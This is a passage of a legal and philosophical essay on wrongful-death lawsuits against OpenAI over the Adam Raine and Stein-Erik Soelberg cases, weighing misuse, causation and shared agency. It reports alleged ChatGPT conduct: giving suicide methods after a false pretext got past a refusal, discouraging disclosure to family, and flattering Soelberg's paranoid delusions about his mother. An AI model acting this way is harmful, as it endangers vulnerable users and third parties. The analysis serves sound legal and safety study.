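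They also object to a change in OpenAI's rules. From 2022, the company's guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse requests for content that promoted, encouraged or depicted self-harm. In May 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI published its first Model Spec, which set out how its models should behave. Under the Spec, the model was to let users in distress feel heard, encourage them to seek support, and not "change or quit the conversation". OpenAI revised the Spec in February 2025, leaving self-harm off the list of disallowed content and covering it under a heading about taking extra care in risky situations.

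The family stretches the 2022 rule by reading it as a ban on any discussion of suicide. Refusing to write something that promotes self-harm is different from refusing to listen to a person who feels suicidal, and cutting that person off may also do harm. The February version still told the model not to encourage or enable self-harm, so the worst replies that the Raines quote would have broken OpenAI's own rules. The better complaint is that OpenAI told its model to stay in these conversations without making sure it could do so safely. In September 2025 a group of clinicians recommended a middle course, in which ChatGPT would respond to any mention of suicidal thoughts by immediately stating that it is not human and directing the user to people who can help.

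The last allegation is that OpenAI detected Adam's distress and did nothing. According to Edelson PC, the company's moderation software flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 per cent confidence. The flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than twenty a week by April. The app's memory had recorded that he was 16. ChatGPT refused requests for the full text of copyrighted books, but neither the flags nor his recorded age stopped a conversation.

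These figures are serious, but not all of them support the family's case. The software gave the last photograph Adam sent, of his preparations, a score of zero for self-harm risk, so it was less capable than the family's lawyers elsewhere suggest. The lawyers also describe an analysis of whole conversations that OpenAI *could* have run, not one it ran and ignored. They stress that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did, but a reply that gives a suicide helpline number also mentions suicide, so the count alone cannot distinguish encouragement from help.

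It is therefore hard to say whether OpenAI *knew*. A score in a database doesn't mean that anyone knew, and possibly no employee ever saw Adam's. That would not clear the company of blame. A company that builds a warning system but has it alert no one has chosen its ignorance more plainly than John, who threw away the treadmill's booklet but had no alarm going off.

### What OpenAI answered

OpenAI called the death a tragedy but argued that a full reading of the chats shows ChatGPT did not cause it. The company said the chatbot directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, Claims Journal (2025) reported. It added that he had told ChatGPT about risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, that began several years before he first used the chatbot. It also pointed to a medicine he was taking that could make such thoughts worse, according to *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features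 before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*.

OpenAI then argued in its filing, quoted by Futurism, that to the extent that Adam's death had any "cause", it resulted in whole or in part from his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. The company's terms required users under 18 to have a parent's permission, and banned using ChatGPT for self-harm and bypassing its safeguards. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

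In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objected that the original complaint used selected portions of the chats that needed more context. It gave the court the transcripts under seal. In December it added that the family had chosen to keep only a portion of them sealed. The objection is fair, since lawyers pick the lines that help them, but a count of referrals also leaves out context.

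The two sides disagree less about Adam's history than about what follows from it. The family's own complaint quotes him telling the model that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. The referrals support OpenAI's case, because someone who has read the same advice a hundred times knows that help exists. But by April, according to the family's figures, Adam was exchanging more than 300 messages a day with the model, and the number of referrals doesn't show whether it refused dangerous questions or gave a helpline number and then answered them.

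### Whether the misuse was foreseeable

Product law distinguishes uses a maker could expect from those it could not. A kitchen chair is intended for sitting. Standing on it to change a light bulb is a misuse, but chairmakers know that people do it, so a chair that collapses under a standing adult may well be defective. Bolting the chair into a van as an extra seat is a misuse its maker could not reasonably have planned for. In *Barker*, the case that gave California its two tests for design defects, an inexperienced operator was hurt while using a high-lift loader on sloping ground. The California Supreme Court faulted the trial judge for directing jurors to the loader's intended use, because they might then have ignored unintended but foreseeable uses.

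Much of what Adam did was close to an intended use of ChatGPT. OpenAI had written instructions for how the model should respond to people in distress, so the company can hardly call such conversations unforeseeable.

Asking for suicide methods and lying about the reason, however, were misuse on any view. In one exchange, the model at first held back and offered crisis resources, but it answered after Adam gave a false, innocent-sounding reason for asking. This misuse was foreseeable, because lying about one's reasons is one of the most obvious ways to get around a rule. OpenAI had also written in its February 2025 Model Spec that the assistant "might cause harm by simply following user or developer instructions", and gave self-harm instructions as an example.

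OpenAI also had reason to expect that long conversations would weaken its safeguards, though it is less clear when it learned this. On the day the Raines sued, it wrote in a post that as a conversation grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". According to Edelson PC, GPT-4o had scored 100 per cent on single-message tests for self-harm instructions, but 73.5 per cent once OpenAI tested it over several turns. Anyone who ran the second test could have found the problem, but OpenAI published that result in August 2025, four months after Adam's death, so it does not prove what the company knew in April.

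A misuse would have to be quite unlike Raine's to be unforeseeable. For example, an adult might hide every sign of distress and defeat the safeguards with a technical attack that no researcher had described. Even then, OpenAI would have to prove that the misuse was the sole cause of the harm, so it is unlikely to win on this defence alone. The words "in part" point to its fallback, comparative fault.

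### What a ban in the terms of use achieves

A use that the maker's own terms prohibit can be unforeseeable, but the prohibition does not make it so. People seldom write rules against things they cannot imagine anyone doing. A clause against bypassing safeguards is good evidence that OpenAI expected users to try, and a clause about self-harm is evidence that it expected them to raise the subject. The legal test is whether the general kind of use was foreseeable, and Adam's was an ordinary example of its kind. OpenAI might answer that lawyers draft such terms broadly, and that a ban on all "bypassing" does not show foresight of any particular trick. This is true, but the test does not require foresight that specific.

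The terms are a contract that entitles OpenAI to close an account, but they do little to limit its liability for injury. The California Supreme Court held in *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Co.* (1964) that a car dealer could not escape strict liability for a buyer's injuries by restricting its obligations in the sales contract. Adam was also a minor, and minors in California can usually cancel their contracts.

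The terms are a weak warning, because a warning has to reach people when they need it, and a clause that someone accepted months earlier while signing up for homework help does not. They are most useful as evidence that Adam was at fault, since a person who knowingly breaks a safety rule has usually been careless of his own safety. OpenAI would have to show that he knew the rule, or at least understood that he was getting around a restriction. The false reason he gave suggests that he did understand this, at least in that exchange.

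It also matters whether OpenAI enforced its rule on parental consent. If the app had recorded Adam's age, OpenAI could have asked whether his parents had agreed. If it did not ask, it cannot rely much on the rule.

### When suicide breaks the chain of causation

OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT did not cause the death raises two issues. One is the factual question of whether the chats made a substantial difference. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts do not settle this, because encouragement is most likely to harm someone already at risk, and the law generally holds a wrongdoer responsible even when the victim was unusually vulnerable. But those earlier thoughts do make the evidence harder to interpret. The Raines point out that his use and his messages about self-harm rose steeply after February 2025, when OpenAI revised its rules. A boy whose illness was getting worse for other reasons might also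 have used ChatGPT more and written more about self-harm. The chats and the illness could also have made each other worse, and the timing alone cannot show how much the model contributed.

The other issue is whether Adam's own act, because it came last, relieves everyone who acted before him of responsibility. Courts long treated suicide as a free choice that breaks the causal chain between an earlier wrong and the death. A California appeal court softened this rule in *Tate v. Canonica* (1960). It held that a careless defendant is not liable if the person understood what suicide was and had the power to control the act, but may be liable if the carelessness caused a mental illness that produced an uncontrollable impulse. If the defendant meant to cause serious distress, it is enough that the distress was a substantial factor in the death.

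That test fits Adam's case badly. He planned, hesitated, changed his mind and looked for someone to stop him, which does not sound like an uncontrollable impulse. On a strict reading of *Tate*, OpenAI would have a strong defence to the negligence claims, and evidence of more careful planning by Adam would strengthen it.

There is an exception for defendants whose duty was to prevent that act. In *Meier v. Ross General Hospital* (1968), the California Supreme Court held that a hospital with reason to think a disturbed patient will harm himself must take reasonable care to prevent it. It would make no sense to impose that duty and then excuse the hospital because the patient did what it was supposed to prevent. Britain's House of Lords applied this reasoning most clearly in *Reeves v. Commissioner of Police* (1999). Police officers knew that a prisoner was a suicide risk and carelessly left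 him the means to kill himself. The judges accepted that he was of sound mind and had acted deliberately, but they still held the police liable. They halved the compensation because he was partly responsible for his death. A court can therefore hold a person responsible for his own suicide and still hold others liable for failing to prevent it.

OpenAI had no custody of Adam, and it can cite a California case about counselling by people who weren't therapists. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the state's Supreme Court refused to hold pastors liable after a young man they had counselled died by suicide. The court decided that they had no legal duty to refer him to professionals, partly because such a duty might discourage people from offering informal help. A chatbot used for emotional support looks more like a pastor than a hospital ward. If pastors need not refer anyone, a company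 whose chatbot did so a hundred times appears to have done more than the law requires.

The comparison works only against part of the family's case. The claim in *Nally* was mainly that the pastors had failed to prevent a death. The Raines also allege a failure to intervene, but they further allege that ChatGPT supplied instructions, praised the plan and talked Adam out of being found. The duty not to do those things doesn't depend on a special relationship. If the duty is to avoid helping a suicidal person to die, the help is wrong because he might use it, and it would be strange if his using it ended the company's liability. *Nally* makes OpenAI's position much stronger on the failure to intervene alone. The Raines would then have to argue that by scanning messages for self-harm, the company had taken on a duty to respond. An awkward consequence of that argument is that a company could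 avoid the duty by not scanning.

### Youth, crisis and dependence

Adam's moral blame for breaking the rules depends on how much control and knowledge he had, and his youth reduces both without removing either. In *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), the US Supreme Court barred the death penalty for crimes committed before the age of 18 because young people are more impulsive, are more open to outside pressure, and have characters that are still forming. The point about outside pressure fits this case closely if the pressure came from ChatGPT. Still, people blame 16-year-olds for cheating in exams, and few would excuse Adam because of his age if he had lied to ChatGPT to get an essay written.

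A suicidal crisis reduces a person's blame even if he can still plan carefully, hide an injury and invent a cover story, because he may be unable to feel the force of any reason for staying alive. Adam's skill in getting around a safeguard shows that he could pursue a goal, but not that he could step back and judge it. Blame for the outcome requires that second ability, and OpenAI argues as if the first proved it. Somebody could reasonably hold Adam responsible for the lie but not for his death.

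Dependence is more difficult because people sometimes bring it on themselves. A drunk driver is to blame for a crash even if he could not steer, because he was sober when he started drinking and knew where it might lead. Philosophers call this tracing, the idea that a person who lacks control now may still be to blame because of an earlier, informed choice. In Adam's case, tracing leads back to when he was asking ChatGPT about chemical symbols. He had no reason then to expect that by March he would be spending nearly four hours a day with the program. OpenAI knew far more about how heavy use develops, so if anyone could have foreseen his dependence, the company could have.

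A company's right to rely on a user's fault that its product encouraged depends on what the encouragement was. If ChatGPT had merely been easy to fool, Adam would still be responsible for his lie. The Raines, however, allege that just before he gave his false reason, the model told him it could help with a purpose of that kind. OpenAI could fairly reply that an offer to help with legitimate work is not an invitation to lie, and that thousands of honest users receive the same offer. But Adam gave the false reason after months of messages about his own suicidal thoughts, which makes it hard to say that ChatGPT was really deceived, just as it would be for a pharmacist who had heard a customer talk about dying for months and then accepted an innocent explanation of why he needed the pills.

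Adam's lie seems to reduce OpenAI's responsibility somewhat when the model had no reason to doubt it, but very little when the conversation had already exposed it. The lie would therefore give the company a partial defence for some of ChatGPT's replies, but no defence for those Adam received while telling the truth.

### The case for holding users responsible

The effect on other users is a better defence of OpenAI's position than a list of the terms Raine broke. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). They include crime novelists, nurses, philosophy students, bereaved parents, and people who have lived with suicidal thoughts for years and want to discuss them without setting off an alarm. If a user's lie never shifts responsibility, a company has to treat all of them as possible liars, and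 it will refuse to answer a nurse to avoid answering a boy who pretends to be one.

Altman has made a version of this argument. In October 2025 he wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of concern for mental health, and that this had made it less useful or enjoyable for many users who had no mental health problems. He promised to relax most of the restrictions and to "treat adult users like adults". The Raines' lawyers quote the post as proof of indifference. But adults have a real interest in reading and discussing dark things without supervision. That includes adults with depression, who still have the right to run their own lives. A rule that treats their choices as symptoms is demeaning, and it may lead them to hide what they feel.

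The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), offers a way to decide when such choices relieve others of responsibility. He imagines a city that has to dig up and move hazardous waste. Officials fence the site and warn the residents, but one person goes in out of curiosity and is hurt. Scanlon thinks the officials may have done enough. In his view, the person's choice matters because a chance to avoid harm by choosing well is a valuable protection, and the city gave him a good one along with the fence. The choice does not show that he deserved to be hurt. How well a choice protects people depends on the conditions in which they make it.

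Scanlon's reasoning favours the company when the user is an adult who understands the product, is not in crisis and lies to get past a refusal. Such a user has a good chance to avoid the harm, and making the refusal lie-proof would deprive many other people of something they value. In Adam's case, the reasoning favours his parents. He was in a poor condition to use the warnings, and his family says that ChatGPT, which gave them, was also telling him to keep away from his mother. The interests of adults matter less to his case than they seem to, because a company can protect a 16-year-old without refusing a nurse if it knows which user is which. OpenAI's own terms treated minors differently, and its software allegedly had the information to do the same.

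Age checks will not resolve the harder cases, since adults have crises too. Some measures protect adults while still respecting their choices. In the same February update, OpenAI announced a feature that lets an adult name a trusted contact, who would receive a notification if the user seemed to need support. A person can choose a contact while well and benefit from it later in a crisis, but those who most need a contact may be the least likely to name one.

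### The coordinated cases and the states' lawsuits

In *Order Re* (2026), dated 3 February, Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco Superior Court coordinated twelve California lawsuits, including the Raines', as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431). Coordination lets one judge handle the shared questions so that different courts do not reach conflicting answers. Seven other claimants or families had asked for it, and OpenAI supported them. The Raines, whose case was the oldest, opposed it. The order also paused further challenges to the claimants' pleadings until a coordination judge was in place.

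That judge, Ethan Schulman, had 33 lawsuits before him by 1 December 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The news site describes the central legal question as whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, so strict product liability does not apply. If OpenAI wins this point, it will no longer need the misuse defence, but the negligence claims will remain, along with the questions about foresight, causation and Adam's own share of responsibility. An October announcement by Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group representing several claimants, gives no trial date and reports no ruling on the pleadings.

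A newer case would test OpenAI's arguments on different facts. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. His family alleges that he had no history of mental illness and that ChatGPT, unprompted, drew him into bleak philosophical conversations after he mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius. When he asked whether he should kill himself, it allegedly neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone. If this is accurate, OpenAI cannot point to years of earlier risk. The family also does not describe him using any trick to get past a safeguard. He died a year after Adam, by which time OpenAI must have known that a teenager might use ChatGPT in this way.

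State governments have brought claims that depend less on what any user did. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the main charge is that the company told the public, and parents especially, that its products were safe when they were not. The states also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. Some of the complaints say that users can easily get round certain safeguards. OpenAI blames the user for such evasion in the Raines' case, while the states argue that it is a reason the company should not have called the product safe.

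## Stein-Erik Soelberg and ChatGPT: whether a user and a model act together

Suzanne Adams never used ChatGPT, whereas Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine took part in the conversations that allegedly harmed them. Adams, who was 83, lived in Greenwich, Connecticut, with her son Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker who spent months telling the chatbot that people were watching him. In early August 2025 he killed her and then himself. Her estate and his have each sued OpenAI over the same chats. The chats also raise a question that the invented companion app left open: whether a user and a model can do something together, as two people who paint a house do, or whether their contributions merely combine.

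### What Soelberg and ChatGPT wrote

Soelberg was unwell before he started using ChatGPT. Hagens Berman, the law firm representing his estate, says his decline began in 2018. He and his wife divorced, and he showed signs of dangerous drinking and suicidal behaviour. He later went to ChatGPT for comfort and advice, and spent hundreds of hours with GPT-4o, the model Adam Raine had used.

Part of the record is public because Soelberg posted several hours of YouTube videos in which he scrolls through his chats. Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay (2025), in *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over 'paranoid delusions'*, describe ChatGPT telling him in these videos that he is not mentally ill and that he has a divine purpose. Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations* recounts further examples given by Adams's estate. When a blinking printer in her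 home office disturbed him, ChatGPT allegedly told him it was "not just a printer" but a surveillance device. When he said that his mother and a friend of hers had tried to poison him through his car's vents, the model allegedly treated this as part of a coordinated assassination attempt. He also asked it to decode shop receipts and shipping delays. It listed more than ten attempts on his life and praised him for surviving them.

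Soelberg brought up the blinking printer and the car vents, and ChatGPT, if the quotations are fair, added the surveillance device and the coordinated attempt. This is a fairly clear case of co-authored output, but one exchange that Hagens Berman quotes suggests that ChatGPT did more than follow his lead. Soelberg writes that he "kept resisting" its claims that he was a genius with divine powers of observation, and he gives the glory to God. ChatGPT replies with a story about a thousand people walking down a street, of whom only one stops at some plastic and wires, works out their history and links them to a divine command. It then tells him, "That person is you." If Soelberg's account is accurate, ChatGPT had pressed these claims on him for some time before he accepted them. The earlier messages would show whether he remembered this correctly.

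In the public chats, Soelberg and ChatGPT never discuss killing his mother or himself. The estate's lawyers say OpenAI has declined to give them the full chat history. Soelberg also chose what to post, so the videos may leave out replies that contradicted him.

### Two lawsuits and one ruling

First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued OpenAI, Sam Altman, Microsoft and twenty unnamed OpenAI employees and investors in San Francisco Superior Court on 11 December 2025. Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft, Sam Altman sued for wrongful death in murder-suicide case* (2025) reports that the bank called the suit the first against an AI company to allege harm to a third party. The suit is now one of the coordinated California cases, although the bank joined the Raines in opposing coordination, according to the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

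Emily Lyons, who administers Soelberg's estate, sued OpenAI and Altman in federal court in San Francisco on 29 December. She did not sue Microsoft, but her claims are otherwise much the same as the bank's, including strict liability, negligence and wrongful death. The bank dates the deaths to 3 August and says police found the bodies two days later, while Lyons dates the deaths to 5 August.

OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss Lyons's case or pause it while the state case went ahead, arguing that running both would waste the courts' resources, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Says State Action Should Take Lead In ChatGPT Murder-Suicide Case* (2026). It relied on *Colorado River*, a 1976 Supreme Court decision that lets a federal court step aside for a parallel state case in exceptional circumstances. Chief Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026. He found "substantial doubt" that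 the state case would resolve everything in the federal one, and wrote that OpenAI's lawyers "repeatedly misstate the law" by suggesting that federal courts must defer, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports. He also rejected OpenAI's argument that the two suits were forum shopping or an attempt to collect twice for the same events, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

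Seeborg denied a motion to dismiss but did not decide whether ChatGPT was defective or whether it caused either death. Hagens Berman's website correctly lists the denial, but readers could easily mistake it for a ruling on the strength of the claims. The firm's timeline shows no later ruling.

Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* quotes the judge as saying that whether the model encouraged violence to others in a way that caused Adams's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it encouraged self-harm in a way that caused Soelberg's. He made the same point about the duty to warn, since OpenAI may have known more about one of these risks than the other.

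### A victim outside the conversation

Adams's estate has the advantage on the question of the victim's own fault, because Adams typed nothing, accepted no terms of use and told no lie to get past a safeguard. She also never had the choice that Scanlon regards as a valuable protection, unlike the man in his waste site example, who has seen the fence before he wanders in.

California law gives bystanders strong protection against defective products. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), a driver lost control of a nearly new car, allegedly because its drive shaft had come loose, and hit another car. The California Supreme Court let the people in the other car rely on strict liability, reasoning that bystanders should have, if anything, more protection than buyers, who can at least inspect a car and choose a reputable maker. Adams had no say in which chatbot her son used or how he used it.

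Foresight and causation are harder for her estate to prove. OpenAI's rules for users in distress show that it foresaw self-harm, but the bank has to show that it also knew, or should have known, that a chatbot could help turn a deluded user against someone he lived with. That risk is not hard to foresee, since paranoid beliefs are usually about other people and a man who rarely goes out has few people around him except those he lives with. But Soelberg killed his mother deliberately, while the collision in Elmore's case was an accident. A deliberate crime, like a suicide, can break the causal chain, with a similar exception for defendants who had a duty to guard against it.

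Soelberg's estate has a better case on foresight, but it represents a man who helped write the chats and then killed someone. Comparative fault could reduce its compensation, and some courts refuse to compensate people at all for the consequences of their own crimes. In *Henderson v Dorset Healthcare* (2020), a woman with paranoid schizophrenia had killed her mother during a psychotic episode, and the health trust treating her admitted negligence in not returning her to hospital. The UK Supreme Court still rejected her whole claim, because her losses came from a killing for which a criminal court had convicted her of manslaughter. British law doesn't bind an American judge, no court convicted Soelberg, and Lyons's case centres on Soelberg's suicide. But OpenAI could argue that the suicide was a consequence of the killing.

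Taking part also matters morally, because it can limit what a person can complain about. A man who asks for a horror story can't complain that it frightened him, because he knew what he was asking for. Soelberg gave up this kind of complaint only as far as he understood what he was taking part in, and he seems to have understood very little. Adams gave up no complaint, because she took no part in the conversations.

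### Whether they investigated the plot together

If Soelberg and ChatGPT did something together, the best candidate is their investigation of a supposed plot. He brought evidence for months, ChatGPT interpreted it, and the plot grew. A killing is a poorer candidate because they never planned one in the public chats. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a later suit against OpenAI that makes this more serious allegation about a different user. It alleges that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then gave her a "personalized plan" for murdering him.

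In *Shared Intention* (1993), the philosopher Michael Bratman gives a well-known account of what it takes for two people to share an intention. Suppose they want to paint a house together. Each must intend that *they* paint it, and that this come about because of both their intentions and through plans that fit together. If one insists on red all over and the other on blue all over, their plans do not fit. All of this must also be common knowledge, so that each knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on.

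Soelberg probably intended that he and ChatGPT investigate together. They professed love for each other, and his mother's estate alleges that he hoped to rejoin the chatbot in an afterlife. It is much less clear that ChatGPT intended anything. Bratman leaves some room for a machine to have intentions, because he identifies an intention by what it does rather than by how it feels. An intention settles what to do, guides later planning and is not reconsidered without a reason. GPT-4o's stored memories and resubmitted chat history had a little of this effect, since later replies could build on the list of assassination attempts once it existed.

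ChatGPT's sycophancy made the partnership feel close, but it is evidence that the model and Soelberg were not acting together. If Soelberg had written that he now thought the plot was a symptom of his illness, a model inclined to agree with him might well have congratulated him on his insight, then returned to the plot as soon as he did. A model that behaves this way has no plan of its own. The best evidence on the other side is the exchange in which he "kept resisting", because it suggests that ChatGPT held to a claim when he pushed back. However, he was resisting a compliment, and insisting on a compliment is still flattery. Engineers could test whether the model would have followed him by inserting a firm denial at different places in the logs and seeing how it responds.

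Their plans fit together, since Soelberg supplied oddities and ChatGPT told him what they meant. But Bratman's conditions also require both parties to *intend* the fit. In his example, a gangster intends that the two of you go to New York together, but plans to achieve this by locking you in the boot of his car, which bypasses your will. If ChatGPT had no intention, common knowledge is missing too, because Soelberg could believe it had one but couldn't know it. Not meeting these conditions doesn't quite rule out a shared intention, since Bratman's *Shared Agency* (2014) presents them as sufficient and allows that there may be other ways to have one.

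Margaret Gilbert's theory looks more promising for a machine because it begins with what people express to each other. In *Walking Together* (1990), she considers two people out for a walk. If one draws ahead without a word, the other has the right to rebuke him, and neither may go home without the other's agreement. Two strangers who happen to walk side by side have no such rights. Gilbert says these rights come from a joint commitment, which people create when each openly expresses that they are ready to be committed with the other to doing something as one body, and both know it.

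ChatGPT told Soelberg "I'm with you, heart and soul", and it is hard to think of a clearer expression of readiness to act with him. But the readiness must also be real. If Soelberg had accused ChatGPT of deserting him, it could have produced an apology, but it had nothing to lose by deserting him and no way to hold itself to a promise. Gilbert requires partners to be able to bind themselves, so Keshet's claim that a model cannot commit itself to anything is more convincing here than as a general theory of meaning.

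Even so, Gilbert helps explain Soelberg's side. A man who believes he has made a joint commitment will feel that leaving is a betrayal. The man with the companion app could have closed it, and this counted against him. Soelberg could have closed ChatGPT just as easily, but to him it would have meant abandoning a friend who believed him. His mother's estate alleges that the chatbot constantly told him he could trust nobody else.

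Christopher Kutz sets a weaker condition than either of them. In *Complicity* (2000), he argues that people act together when they act with overlapping participatory intentions, meaning intentions to do their own parts in achieving a collective end. They need not intend that the others do theirs, or know much about each other's plans. Soelberg had such an intention if he collected receipts as his part of the investigation. But acting together also requires another participant with such an intention, so the doubts about ChatGPT's intentions apply here too.

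The people who built and launched GPT-4o did act together in Kutz's sense, since each of them did a part and meant it as a part of the whole. For Kutz, members of a group are accountable for what they do together even if their own contributions made no difference. This partly supports the bank's decision to sue unnamed employees. But they acted together to launch a product, and the bank needs a separate argument about foresight to connect the launch to a killing in Greenwich.

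### Weaker forms of partnership

The comparison with a record is imperfect because ChatGPT can respond. *A Minimal Architecture for Joint Action* (Cordula Vesper, Stephen Butterfill and colleagues, 2010) describes a much less demanding kind of cooperation, in which each agent needs to represent a goal and its own task, monitor progress, and predict what will happen well enough to adjust. It doesn't need to represent the other agent's task or thoughts. GPT-4o comes close to meeting these conditions, since it fitted each reply to what Soelberg had just written, but it is doubtful whether it had the relevant goal. The aim of uncovering a plot existed in the chats, while training had shaped the model towards other things, such as replies that people rated highly.

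If the chats count as minimal joint action, it is a mistake to judge either side's messages alone. A remark about a blinking printer is only an eccentric worry until somebody confirms it, and the same confirmation would be harmless in a spy story. But a parent and a toddler rolling a ball to each other are also engaged in minimal joint action, so we can't use the label to decide whom to blame when something goes wrong.

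In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018), Sven Nyholm accepts that self-driving cars and military robots are agents of a limited kind. They pursue goals in a narrow domain and collaborate with people, but as subordinates whom people supervise and can override. He compares this to an adult and a child who rob a bank on the adult's initiative. The adult is responsible even if the child does most of the work. To find the responsible human behind a machine, Nyholm suggests asking who supervises it, who can stop it, whose preferences it follows, and who can best monitor and understand how it works.

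For ChatGPT, these questions do not all have the same answer. The model followed Soelberg's preferences, at least on the surface, and he could stop any conversation. OpenAI could monitor the whole system and change or withdraw the model. It did replace GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5, a few days after the deaths. The driver of one of Nyholm's cars can see through the windscreen that it is drifting, but Soelberg was relying on ChatGPT to tell him what was happening around him, so he was in no position to supervise it. By most of Nyholm's criteria, the responsible human side was therefore OpenAI.

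### The company as the other agent

Another way to describe the case involves only Soelberg and OpenAI, without treating the model as a partner. A fairground machine might tell every customer, for a coin, that he is right to be suspicious of the people around him. The owner never meets the customers or chooses a particular answer, but he decided to have a machine that agrees with everyone. The bank describes GPT-4o similarly. According to Collins and colleagues, it alleges that OpenAI instructed the model not to challenge false premises and to stay engaged even when a conversation involved "imminent real-world harm". It also alleges that OpenAI compressed months of safety testing into a week to launch a day before Google. If this is right, the replies resulted from a policy, and OpenAI is responsible for that policy.

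This is the most convincing reading of the case. It doesn't depend on disputed claims about what a language model can intend, and it explains the features that made ChatGPT seem like a partner. But it only partly supports the bank's lawyers, who accuse ChatGPT of putting a target on Adams's back. OpenAI set its policy for hundreds of millions of users and had probably never heard of her, so the policy may have been reckless without being aimed at anyone. OpenAI would then be responsible for taking a risk with people like Adams, which is a serious charge but different from persuading her son that she was an enemy.

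The fairground machine is also simpler than ChatGPT because it gives only one answer, while GPT-4o challenged some users and flattered others, depending partly on what they wrote. OpenAI could use this difference to argue that Soelberg drew the worst replies out of a mostly harmless product. To answer this, the bank would need evidence that the model generally went along with paranoid users, which chat-log studies may be able to provide.

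### Delusion as an excuse

In 1843, Daniel M'Naghten, who believed that the government was persecuting him, killed the prime minister's secretary. English judges then advised courts to treat a deluded but otherwise sane defendant as though his delusion were true. If he kills someone he imagines is in the act of trying to kill him, he goes free, because he would have been defending himself. If he kills someone he imagines has ruined his reputation, he is guilty, because revenge would still have been a crime. Under this rule, it would matter a great deal whether Soelberg thought his mother had tried to poison him once or was about to do it again.

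The rule requires a man with a distorted view of the world to respond sensibly to the world as he sees it. Connecticut's insanity defence instead applies if, because of mental disease, the person lacked substantial capacity to appreciate that his conduct was wrongful or to control it. Because Soelberg is dead, no criminal court will decide whether he met that test. Connecticut's test seems a better guide to blame, because other people can usually correct an ordinary mistake, but a person with paranoid delusions may take their corrections as further proof of the plot.

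To the extent that Soelberg's impairment excuses him, who else is to blame depends on how we describe ChatGPT. If it was his partner, we would expect it to carry more of the blame because he was impaired, but a program cannot be ashamed or pay damages. On Nyholm's account, Soelberg was a supervisor who had become unable to supervise, so the task passed to the people who still could. If OpenAI was the only other agent, he was the kind of vulnerable customer it should have planned for. The first description leaves a responsibility gap, while the other two place responsibility on OpenAI.

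His delusion also bears on causation. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that a person's act breaks the causal chain when it is free, deliberate and informed. Soelberg's act may have been deliberate, but he was badly informed, because he thought his mother was part of an assassination plot. The stronger his delusion, the weaker OpenAI's argument that his choice broke the causal chain between the chats and her death.

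OpenAI has a good reply: delusions persist despite contrary evidence. If nothing could have talked Soelberg out of his beliefs, perhaps ChatGPT's agreement made no difference. This reply is stronger against the claim that ChatGPT made him ill than against the claim that it influenced the direction his illness took. Someone with a vague sense of being watched can suspect the neighbours, the government or nobody in particular. The bank argues that ChatGPT helped lead Soelberg to suspect his mother. The full logs could show whether he or ChatGPT first suggested that she was involved.

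Delusion is a much weaker defence in civil court than in criminal court. In *Polmatier v. Russ* (1988), a man had killed his father-in-law, believing the older man was a Chinese spy who was going to kill him. A criminal court acquitted him on grounds of insanity, but the Connecticut Supreme Court held him liable for the death. A common reason for this rule is that, of two innocent people, the one who caused the loss should bear it. California has a similar rule by statute. OpenAI could therefore ask a jury to assign Soelberg a share of the fault, even though he may not be to blame at all.

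### Who had to interrupt

Soelberg could not see that the conversations needed interrupting, and Adams did not know what was in them, so only OpenAI was left to interrupt them. Microsoft allegedly approved GPT-4o's release despite knowing that OpenAI had cut safety testing short, but it could have acted only before the launch.

It is harder to say when OpenAI should have stepped in. A system that waited for Soelberg to threaten his mother might never have acted, since the public chats contain no threat. But the mildest intervention does not require a threat. ChatGPT had no evidence that the printer was spying on him and could have declined to say that it was. As he showed more signs of delusion, it could have told him that it was not a conscious friend and urged him to see a doctor, which his mother's estate alleges it never did. Ending conversations or closing his account would need stronger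 grounds, because either would take away something he relied on.

Some people who think they are being watched are right. A woman who suspects that her former husband has hidden a tracker in her car needs help, and a chatbot that treats her as ill may be repeating what he tells her. ChatGPT can suggest that a mechanic check the car without deciding whether she is right, just as it could have explained to Soelberg why printers blink and suggested that someone else take a look. The check may find the tracker. If the user is deluded, it at least gives him an opinion from outside the chat, though he may reject it, move to another chatbot or decide that ChatGPT has joined the conspiracy. These reactions probably become more likely as he comes to depend on the chatbot, which is a reason to interrupt early.

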